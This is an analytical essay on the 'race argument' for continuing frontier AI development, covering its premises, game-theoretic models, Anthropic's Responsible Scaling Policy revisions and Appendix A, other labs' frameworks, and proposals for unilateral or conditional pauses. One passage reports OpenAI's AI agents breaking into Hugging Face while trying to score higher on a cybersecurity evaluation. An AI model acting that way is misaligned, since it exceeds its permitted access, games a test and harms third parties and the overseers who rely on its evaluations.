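# The race argument for continuing frontier AI development: its logic, whether it can be tested, and which firms it applies to

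## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The race argument is a defence of building artificial intelligence (AI) that the builder thinks could cause a catastrophe. The reasoning is that a developer should keep going because holding back would not stop its rivals and might leave the world less safe. Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have reasoned this way since 2015. Both companies are now frontier labs, meaning their best models are among the most capable in the world.

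*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, gives a short version of the argument. It says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and that Anthropic is building it anyway, which it calls "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if someone will build powerful AI regardless, the world is better off with safety-minded companies in the lead than without them.

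### Four premises and a conclusion

The bet rests on four separate claims. The names below are new here, and developers do not use them.

- Continuation premise: rivals will keep going if this developer stops.
- Replacement premise: rivals will soon reach the capabilities this developer would have reached.
- Comparison premise: the rivals who take its place will be more dangerous than this developer.
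- Influence premise: a developer must stay at the frontier to do useful safety research and to shape rivals' conduct and the law.

Under this argument, a developer may continue even when the risk is high, because only the difference in risk between continuing and stopping matters. For example, a developer might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it continues and 25% if it stops (the numbers are invented). The argument supports continuing, and would support it just as strongly at 60% and 65%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not can therefore work at a frontier lab without contradiction. It also means that, under the argument, no level of risk is enough by itself to justify stopping.

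One sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains all four premises. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

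Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. Continuation and replacement are easy to conflate, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He reasons that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges from data and computing power. But rivals might keep going and still be years behind, because they lack chips or had relied on the leader's discoveries. Replacement would then be false. Stopping would delay powerful AI by those years, and the developer would have to weigh that delay against the chance that a worse developer eventually builds it.

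Continuation can fail even if every rival could catch up quickly. Perhaps they were hurrying mainly because they feared this developer, and would gladly stop once it did. That failure damages the argument most, because by stopping, the developer would end the race it blames on others.

Suppose next that rivals would carry on and catch up within months, but would be exactly as careful. Without the comparison premise, the conclusion weakens from "we should continue" to "it makes little difference whether we do", unless the developer's research or influence changes the outcome. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. That supports the idea that differences between developers can matter, but it does not settle which developer is more careful, and every developer has an interest in claiming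 that it is.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the influence premise. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that convincing evidence that large models are dangerous has to come from large models. Anthropic conceded that one could imagine safety research going well on smaller systems, but did not believe this was the case. A company could leave the race and keep its research if that judgement is wrong, or if other labs opened their models to outsiders. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes something close to such opening, calling on every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The more such access spreads, the less safety researchers need to work for a company that builds frontier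 models. If they no longer needed to, the case for continuing would rest on the comparison premise alone.

### Kinds of restraint

"Stopping" covers several acts. One is unilateral restraint, in which a party slows, stops or withholds something without any promise that others will do the same. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2022, when it had trained the first version of Claude and, by its own later account, chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

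Conditional restraint begins or continues only if named others also hold back. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That promise was unilateral, but the 2026 version makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

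Coordinated restraint means that several parties hold back together, by agreement or by law. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that leaned toward this approach. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

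The race argument works only against unilateral restraint. A conditional promise carries much less risk for the developer, because it lapses if rivals race. An agreement that binds every rival makes the continuation premise false. Amodei could therefore make the race argument in January and sign the employees' statement in July without contradicting himself on this point.

It also matters whether a developer stops training or only slows it. If it stops, its capabilities stand still. OpenAI stopped for a time in 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing, where companies keep training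 models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Elon Musk, his co-founder, that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

These choices affect a company's position in a race differently. A company that stops training loses its lead month by month, where the lead is the time the next developer needs to match its present capability. A company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue and some public influence, but it keeps the capability and can use the model to build the next one. Withholding a model also does not prevent accidents inside the company. The Hugging Face breach came out of a test, so not selling the model would not have prevented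 it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

If one developer holds back, whether its rivals do the same depends on what they want. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this situation. In both, developers A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The values are only illustrative.

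In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for either side is to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would keep a promise to hold back, A would still gain a point by breaking its own. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than one point for racing, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player does. Repeated play can also help, if a player that races today loses the other's cooperation later.

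In an assurance game, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, neither side wants to race if the other holds back.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should copy whatever it expects B to do. If B holds back, A earns 4 by holding back and 3 by racing; if B races, A earns 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once each side expects them. If p is the chance that B holds back, A earns 1 + 3p on average by holding back and 2 + p by racing. These are equal at p = ½, so A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Developers might be in this game if each feared a catastrophe so much that winning a reckless race looked worse to it than a shared slowdown. They would need credible promises and a way to check on one another, but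 not penalties.

The continuation premise is true in the prisoner's dilemma, because the rival races whatever the developer does. In the assurance game it is true only while the rival expects the developer to race, and a developer who announces that rivals will never stop helps to make it true.

In July 2026, Axios described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma and quoted Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had signed the employees' statement, as saying that survival required coordination to slow down. Such appeals do not show which game the labs are in, because players in both games prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A better test would be whether a lab would stop if it were sure the others would.

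### Where the argument came from

The reasoning began as a warning in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer of them. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. In most versions of the model, the danger grows with the number of teams. It is lowest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own.

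The danger also grew with enmity, the paper's term for how much a team minds another team's success. This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on the comparison premise, because the worse each developer thinks a rival's victory would be, the more safety it will give up to prevent it. If all developers think this way, the race becomes more dangerous for everyone.

Two years later, in May 2015, Altman turned this reasoning into a plan. He wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of nonprofit. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails reprinted it in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The public version was milder. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December,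 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, it said that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. The announcement assumes, without arguing the point, that AI is coming regardless. Fortune (2015) reported the founders' concern that commercial interests were steering AI research.

The partners soon disagreed about the comparison premise. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Altman that the company existed partly to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly every mental task). He shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but told Musk that the proposed company structure would let him create one too.

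In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The influence premise was central to their reasons. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on frontier systems, and that it might have preferred slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated rather than the ones it hoped for. By then, the wish to be the careful alternative had helped produce two new competitors. In the 2013 model, adding competitors usually increases the danger. But every team in that model has the same attitude to risk, so it cannot be used to assess the effect of an unusually careful entrant.

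In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Amodei's main objection, as he set it out in 2026, was that the extra time would have been of little use, rather than that rivals would gain from it. The models of the day could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to much effect, so he compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now, with models that do show such behaviour, could greatly reduce the danger. Unlike the race argument, this objection applied only while models were too limited to study usefully, and by his account it no longer applies.

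Others opposed any delay, arguing that China would win. Scott Alexander replied in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that nobody gained a lasting lead from electricity, cars or computers. Rivals copied the technology, and the balance of power hardly changed. A race has a winner when the technology is all-or-nothing, as nuclear weapons were. Alexander thought AI would be like that only if it began to improve itself explosively past some threshold. In that case the winner would have no time to correct its system along the way, so anyone who believes in the race should worry even more about safety.

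In his reply, Alexander was sceptical of the explosive scenario. That scepticism is harder to defend now that Amodei reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. But Alexander is still right that a developer cannot treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety and as a decisive weapon when discussing delay.

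### Firms and states

Developers often move within a paragraph from the argument about rival companies, such as Google, to the separate argument about rival countries, such as China. Amodei did so in January 2026. He said that other companies would replace any company that stopped, and that if every company in the democratic world slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to slow down, given the value of the technology and the lack of any means of enforcement.

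A government can impose a common rule, one limit that binds every developer in the country's industry, so that no firm loses its place by obeying. No such authority exists over states, and a treaty between them depends on each side's ability to check the other. The comparison premise also has a different meaning for states. For firms, the premise is that a rival would take fewer precautions, whereas for states it is usually that a rival government would use AI to dominate others. That could be true even if the rival government's engineers were more careful than anyone else's.

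One version can therefore be sound while the other fails. If Chinese developers were years behind, the states version would lose its replacement premise, but American firms could still replace one another within weeks. If the states version were sound, it would give the United States a reason to stay ahead of China, but it would not give any particular American firm a reason to race the others. Amodei's January essay treats the two races separately. It proposes to deny autocracies the chips they need, so that democracies gain a few years to develop AI more carefully, and to handle the race among democracies' own companies under a common legal framework.

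Role-playing exercises give some idea of how the two races interact. In *Intelligence Rising*, players run the United States, China and large technology companies, all pursuing transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the three lead facilitators' impressions from 43 games. Firms generally raced, stressed safety when they spoke to governments and often neglected it in private. They then sided with their own countries, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The designers built the exercise around a race, so players' racing is weak evidence about real companies. The facilitators' remarks on cooperation are more useful. They reported that cooperation was hard and usually required top-down intervention by a government, and that deception was common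 even after an agreement.

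## The case for continuing while rivals continue

A company that expects its rivals to race, and sees no government ready to impose rules on them all, must decide what to promise on its own. Anthropic first set out its commitments in writing in 2023 and changed them in February 2026. Its explanation of the change is one of the most detailed defences of continuing development that a frontier lab has published.

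The defence rests mainly on a passage in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) about a "collective action problem", meaning that no developer can bring about the outcome they all want by acting alone. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other labs did the same. The company now thinks this was the wrong target, because for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* in February 2026 that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

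Some invented numbers show the reasoning at its strongest. Suppose three labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a fourth, more careful lab has a 1% chance. The total is about 7%. If the careful lab closes and nothing else changes, the total falls to 6%. But closing could also raise the total in two ways that the lab would miss if it considered only its own 1% risk. A lab with a 2% risk could take its place, which would bring the total to 8%. Or, if the careful lab's research and example had been lowering each rival's risk by half a percentage point, each rival's risk would rise to 2.5% and the total to 7.5%.

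With the same numbers, closing the careful lab always lowers the total unless another lab takes its place or its presence makes rivals safer. The case for continuing therefore depends on at least one of these conditions. If the lab's presence also makes rivals hurry, that harm must be subtracted from the benefit.

### From the promise to pause to version 3.4

The 2023 promise to pause was part of a system of if-then commitments, in which each level of capability required a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, defining the second and third in detail and leaving the fourth and beyond for later. It said in October 2024 that it was maintaining the commitment, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

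Also in May 2025, Anthropic put the third level into effect, which mainly guards against people with modest resources using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the costs were reasonable, so up to this level a single company could keep the promise without leaving the race.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that the thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful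 models are out before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but evidence this unclear persuaded few people. Another reason was that politics had moved away from regulation and towards competitiveness.

The remaining reason, and the one most relevant to the race argument, is that Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels by itself. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights, the files that hold a trained model. RAND's top standard is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considered meeting it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it has such safeguards is therefore, in effect, promising to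 pause until governments act.

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by setting the requirements for the higher levels low enough to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Instead it split the policy into a list of what it plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures.

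The two lists differ a good deal. For example, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intended) and fund ambitious security research. For the same stage, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither hackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders could cause a catastrophe with its models, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. So by its own account, Anthropic may keep building AI with less protection than it thinks the situation requires.

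The policy also has a procedure for using the race argument. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must all approve it.

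This is a real check, since it forces the company to make the argument openly and to admit that the danger is high. But Anthropic defines the comparison as one with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which takes for granted that it cannot reduce them. If rivals would slow down when Anthropic did, some of those risks would be avoidable, and the procedure does not require the company to examine whether they would.

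Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026, most recently on 8 July. Its list of versions, updated on 2 December, still shows 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

### The commitments in Appendix A

Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, but it has made commitments that depend on its rivals' position and behavior. Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios, and Anthropic may have to delay in two of them.

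| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
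| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

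In each of the two scenarios that can require a delay, a premise of the race argument fails. The replacement premise is false if Anthropic is well ahead, because rivals will not soon reach its capabilities, and the comparison premise is false if every rival is careful. Appendix A has no separate scenario for rivals who stop, but they would no longer be about to build such a model, so Anthropic would count as being in the lead and would have to delay.

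The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has not promised to wait in that situation, even if every other competitor is careful. Its promises also depend on clear or strong evidence about rivals, so they do not apply when that evidence is lacking. Both Anthropic and outsiders may find such evidence hard to get.

Anthropic keeps the freedom to hold back in this case. In the appendix, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three scenarios. Anthropic (2026) added this in April, after readers had asked for clarity, and said it had also been true of version 3.0. The company has since used some of that freedom. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models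 so that safety and security work could keep up. That is more restraint than a strict reading of the race argument would suggest, though a company gives up less by withholding a model from sale than by stopping training.

When the delays apply depends on the meaning of "highly capable", Anthropic's term for models that cross the policy's threshold for automated research and development. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

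Anthropic may already have met the threshold. It told investors that it had in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. Five days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

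If a highly capable model is imminent, Anthropic's obligations under Appendix A depend on how close and how careful its rivals are. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications.

### The charge of broken promises

The obvious complaint is that Anthropic promised to pause, then withdrew the promise just as keeping it was about to become difficult. The timing partly supports this complaint. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the old policy's next threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this.

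If the model had crossed that threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and show how it had dealt with them, but it would not have automatically triggered a pause. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risks the same day anyway.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong the day it came out. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, and that Anthropic had warned in it that the company might retreat from key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that many people had read the policy as a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gave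 the change qualified support. It preferred honesty about a company's limits to commitments the company would not keep, but it worried that other labs would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic has a good defence against the charge that it broke its own rules. It changed the policy through the policy's own procedure and, by its account, before it reached the levels it could not meet. But people outside the company had wanted the 2023 promise for the case in which keeping it would hurt, and a promise the company can revise in that case offers them little. Appendix A has the same weakness. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes to it, and the board can approve them after consulting the Trust. A rival deciding whether to hold back in the hope that Anthropic will do the same has to allow for such a change.

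### What other labs say about competitors

Other labs had tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct before Anthropic rewrote its policy. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

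Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company said that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did so. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, reserved its most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a model that added nothing to what attackers could already do with other tools would not qualify.

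OpenAI's clause and Appendix A start from opposite defaults. At OpenAI the safeguards stay in place unless a rival's behaviour justifies loosening them, whereas at Anthropic the freedom to continue stays in place unless the rivals' position or behaviour triggers a delay. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's rule, ignorance keeps the safeguards, and under Anthropic's it removes the obligation to wait. (Anthropic's rule is stricter in one respect, since it can require the company to delay development, and OpenAI's clause only limits how far safeguards may fall.)

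Clauses of this kind can also trigger one another. Suppose one lab releases a dangerous system with weak protections. A second lab relaxes its safeguards a little, as its policy allows, and a third can then cite two careless rivals. No lab has broken a rule, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully raise overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

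### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks good practices can also spread from one lab to the rest. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses competition to spread them. This has been Anthropic's main explanation of how it does good by being in the industry. Amodei stresses that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

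Anthropic is supposed to influence the rest of the industry in several ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Competition for staff adds pressure. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

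There is some evidence beyond his own recollection. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, as Anthropic noted in announcing version 3.0. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. The timing is consistent with imitation, but also with companies responding separately to the same public pressure. It is clearer that the frameworks spread than that rivals became more willing to give up time or revenue for safety, and Anthropic itself found the most demanding part of its framework too burdensome to keep on its own.

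Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more power to raise its rivals' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He thinks the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, that it has surely made mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall. That last judgement depends on how much more careful Anthropic has made its rivals and how much it has sped up the field, and nobody has measured either.

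The race to the top rests mostly on the influence premise. It does not require rivals to be reckless by nature, and it works best if they are not, since they have to be willing to copy good practice. That puts it at odds with the comparison premise. The more careful Anthropic makes its rivals, the less it matters which company builds the most powerful AI, and the weaker Anthropic's reason to stay in front. An advocate could answer that rivals would become less careful if the pressure stopped. That may be so, but then the improvement depends on a careful company staying near the frontier indefinitely.

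Amodei still rejects stopping. He considers it infeasible, and also undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes of the last point, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." A pure version of the race argument would not require a company to stop even then, because it would still have to ask whether its rivals would do even worse. Amodei therefore publicly accepts a limit that the argument does not contain, although he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

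### Gaining a lead and spending it

In a more ambitious plan, the careful company tries to get well ahead of its rivals and then uses the lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. Scott Alexander described an early form of this plan, called a "surgical pause", on Astral Codex Ten in 2023. The reasoning was that a careful developer or country can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, so it should save the pause for when models are capable enough for the extra safety work to matter, instead of using it on earlier models from which researchers can learn little.

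The plan returned in late 2026 in Alexander's post "Against SURA". SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is his name for the view that a lab which believes it is building something catastrophic should stop at once whatever others do, and that its employees should resign and warn the public. He objects to a lab stopping on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with most of the post but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a later reply in which Alexander repeated that his first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second choice is a pause that the companies most concerned about alignment arrange among themselves.

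Plan C applies if both of these fail. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies build very powerful and dangerous AI as fast as they can, leaving as much time to spare as possible. They spend that time making it safer and, in Alexander's words, release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful companies beat them. Buterin rejects the plan. So does Irving (2026), who in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* prefers a pause that ends if others do not join it.

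Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason for wanting a lead. Safety takes money and time, because a company has to monitor its models more closely during training and hold back whenever something looks risky. A company with close rivals cannot spare the money and time, whereas one with a lead and some market power can. If the leaders paused now, Decker argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. On that view, a pause today would use up the lead long before it was needed.

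An invented timeline illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a careful lab will have dangerous AI in 18 months if it hurries, and a careless rival, spurred on by the competition and copying what it can, will have it in 24. The careful lab then has six months to study and repair the actual system before the rival has one. If the careful lab stops today instead, the rival has nobody to chase and less to copy, and takes 30 months. The world gets twelve more months before dangerous AI exists, but a careless company is then the first to have it, and no one has studied anything like it.

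| | Careful lab has it | Careless rival has it | Time to study it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab hurries | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Careful lab stops | Never | Month 30 | None |

In this example, Plan C gives up twelve months without dangerous AI in return for six months of work on the real system. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's claim that some dangers appear only in the most advanced models will think those six months very valuable. Someone who expects good safety research on weaker models, or expects governments to act once they have more time, will prefer the later date. The influence premise therefore matters as much here as in the race to the top, but Plan C depends on the part about research.

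Plan C also needs a particular form of the replacement premise. If rivals could match any advance within weeks, the careful lab would have no lead to use for safety work. If they needed many years, it could stop now and gain those years for everyone, with little risk that a worse developer would get there first. The plan makes most sense when the lead is long enough for useful safety work but too short to make stopping attractive. Hurrying to gain a lead also makes rivals hurry, which can shorten that lead.

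Even if six months is enough for the careful lab to repair its own system, the careless rival still finishes its system at month 24, and the lab's work has not made that one safer. The careful lab has to pass on its methods and persuade the rival to use them, convince governments to step in, or use its own repaired system for defence. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people from AI that others build carelessly. If defence turns out to be much harder than attack, the lead will have achieved little.

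The careful lab must also actually slow down when the time comes, even though that is when its new system would be worth most and its staff and investors would lose most by waiting. In the first scenario of Appendix A, Anthropic commits in writing to delay for as long as it has a significant lead and cannot show that the risk is contained. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead, and a company in a hurry will find it easy to believe that its rivals are close behind.

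A lab can also lose its lead through theft. During the months of safety work, the careful lab's computers would hold the most dangerous AI in the world, and anyone who copied its weights would catch up in a day. RAND considered the security standard meant to keep out the most capable state hackers to be out of reach. Until a lab can meet that standard, a less careful government may steal the dangerous AI that the lab raced ahead to build and study.

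## The case for stopping without waiting for rivals

Under Plan C, a careful lab hurries to build the system it fears most. Many people who share that fear think the lab should stop instead, without waiting for its rivals. Some expect a short stop to lead rivals to stop too, and think the lab would lose little if it didn't. Some care more about what governments and the public would conclude if insiders walked away. Others think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it anyway.

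### A pause that can end

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defined the view he opposed as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Three days later, on 3 November, Irving replied with a plan for exactly that case. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. His plan has four parts:

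1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the smaller experiments meant to make models more capable.
2. It defines the pause for itself, in terms of its own teams and projects. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and make it fit what they do.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment work and products instead of dismissing them.
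4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

A pause is much easier to begin if a company defines it for itself. Companies that pause together need one definition that suits all of them, and a limit on large training runs, for example, would barely affect a company that was making most of its progress through small experiments. A company pausing alone can base its definition on how its own teams are already divided.

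Moving staff to products is meant to limit what a lab loses by stopping. Irving told Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in June that people were far from making full use of the models they already had. He expected that if all new training stopped, existing models would still produce enormous growth, and people would still be getting better at using them ten years later. He admitted a trade-off, since stronger models can do more, and probably more cheaply. In *Stop!*, a plea to everyone building frontier AI, Ralston (2026) also argues that the benefits of today's models have only begun to spread. But this is less reassuring if only one lab stops, because its customers can move to a rival's newer model.

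A promise to pause only if rivals pause too carries less risk for a company than stopping alone, but Irving thinks it is too simple to conclude that such a promise is easier to get. A company can pause its own training just by instructing its staff. Keeping a conditional promise also requires it to judge what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and to act on ambiguous evidence. In his experience, companies do not tend to act on that kind of evidence.

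Irving is probably right about how a pause starts, but the same difficulty returns when the lab has to decide whether to resume. A rival might announce a pause and quietly continue small experiments, and the lab would have to judge whether that counted as joining the pause. The difference is that, while it is unsure, a lab that has made a conditional promise keeps training until it has good evidence that the others have stopped, whereas under Irving's plan it has already stopped.

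A lab also risks less by stopping if it can resume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the lab continues, 25% if it stops for good while its rivals race on, and 10% if they stop too. Stopping for good then lowers the risk only if the chance that rivals follow is above one in three. Now suppose the lab would resume after a few months if nobody followed, with a smaller lead and a 21% chance of catastrophe. The pause then lowers the risk if the chance that rivals follow is above one in eleven. However, rivals may be less likely to follow a short pause, because they can wait for it to end.

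Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

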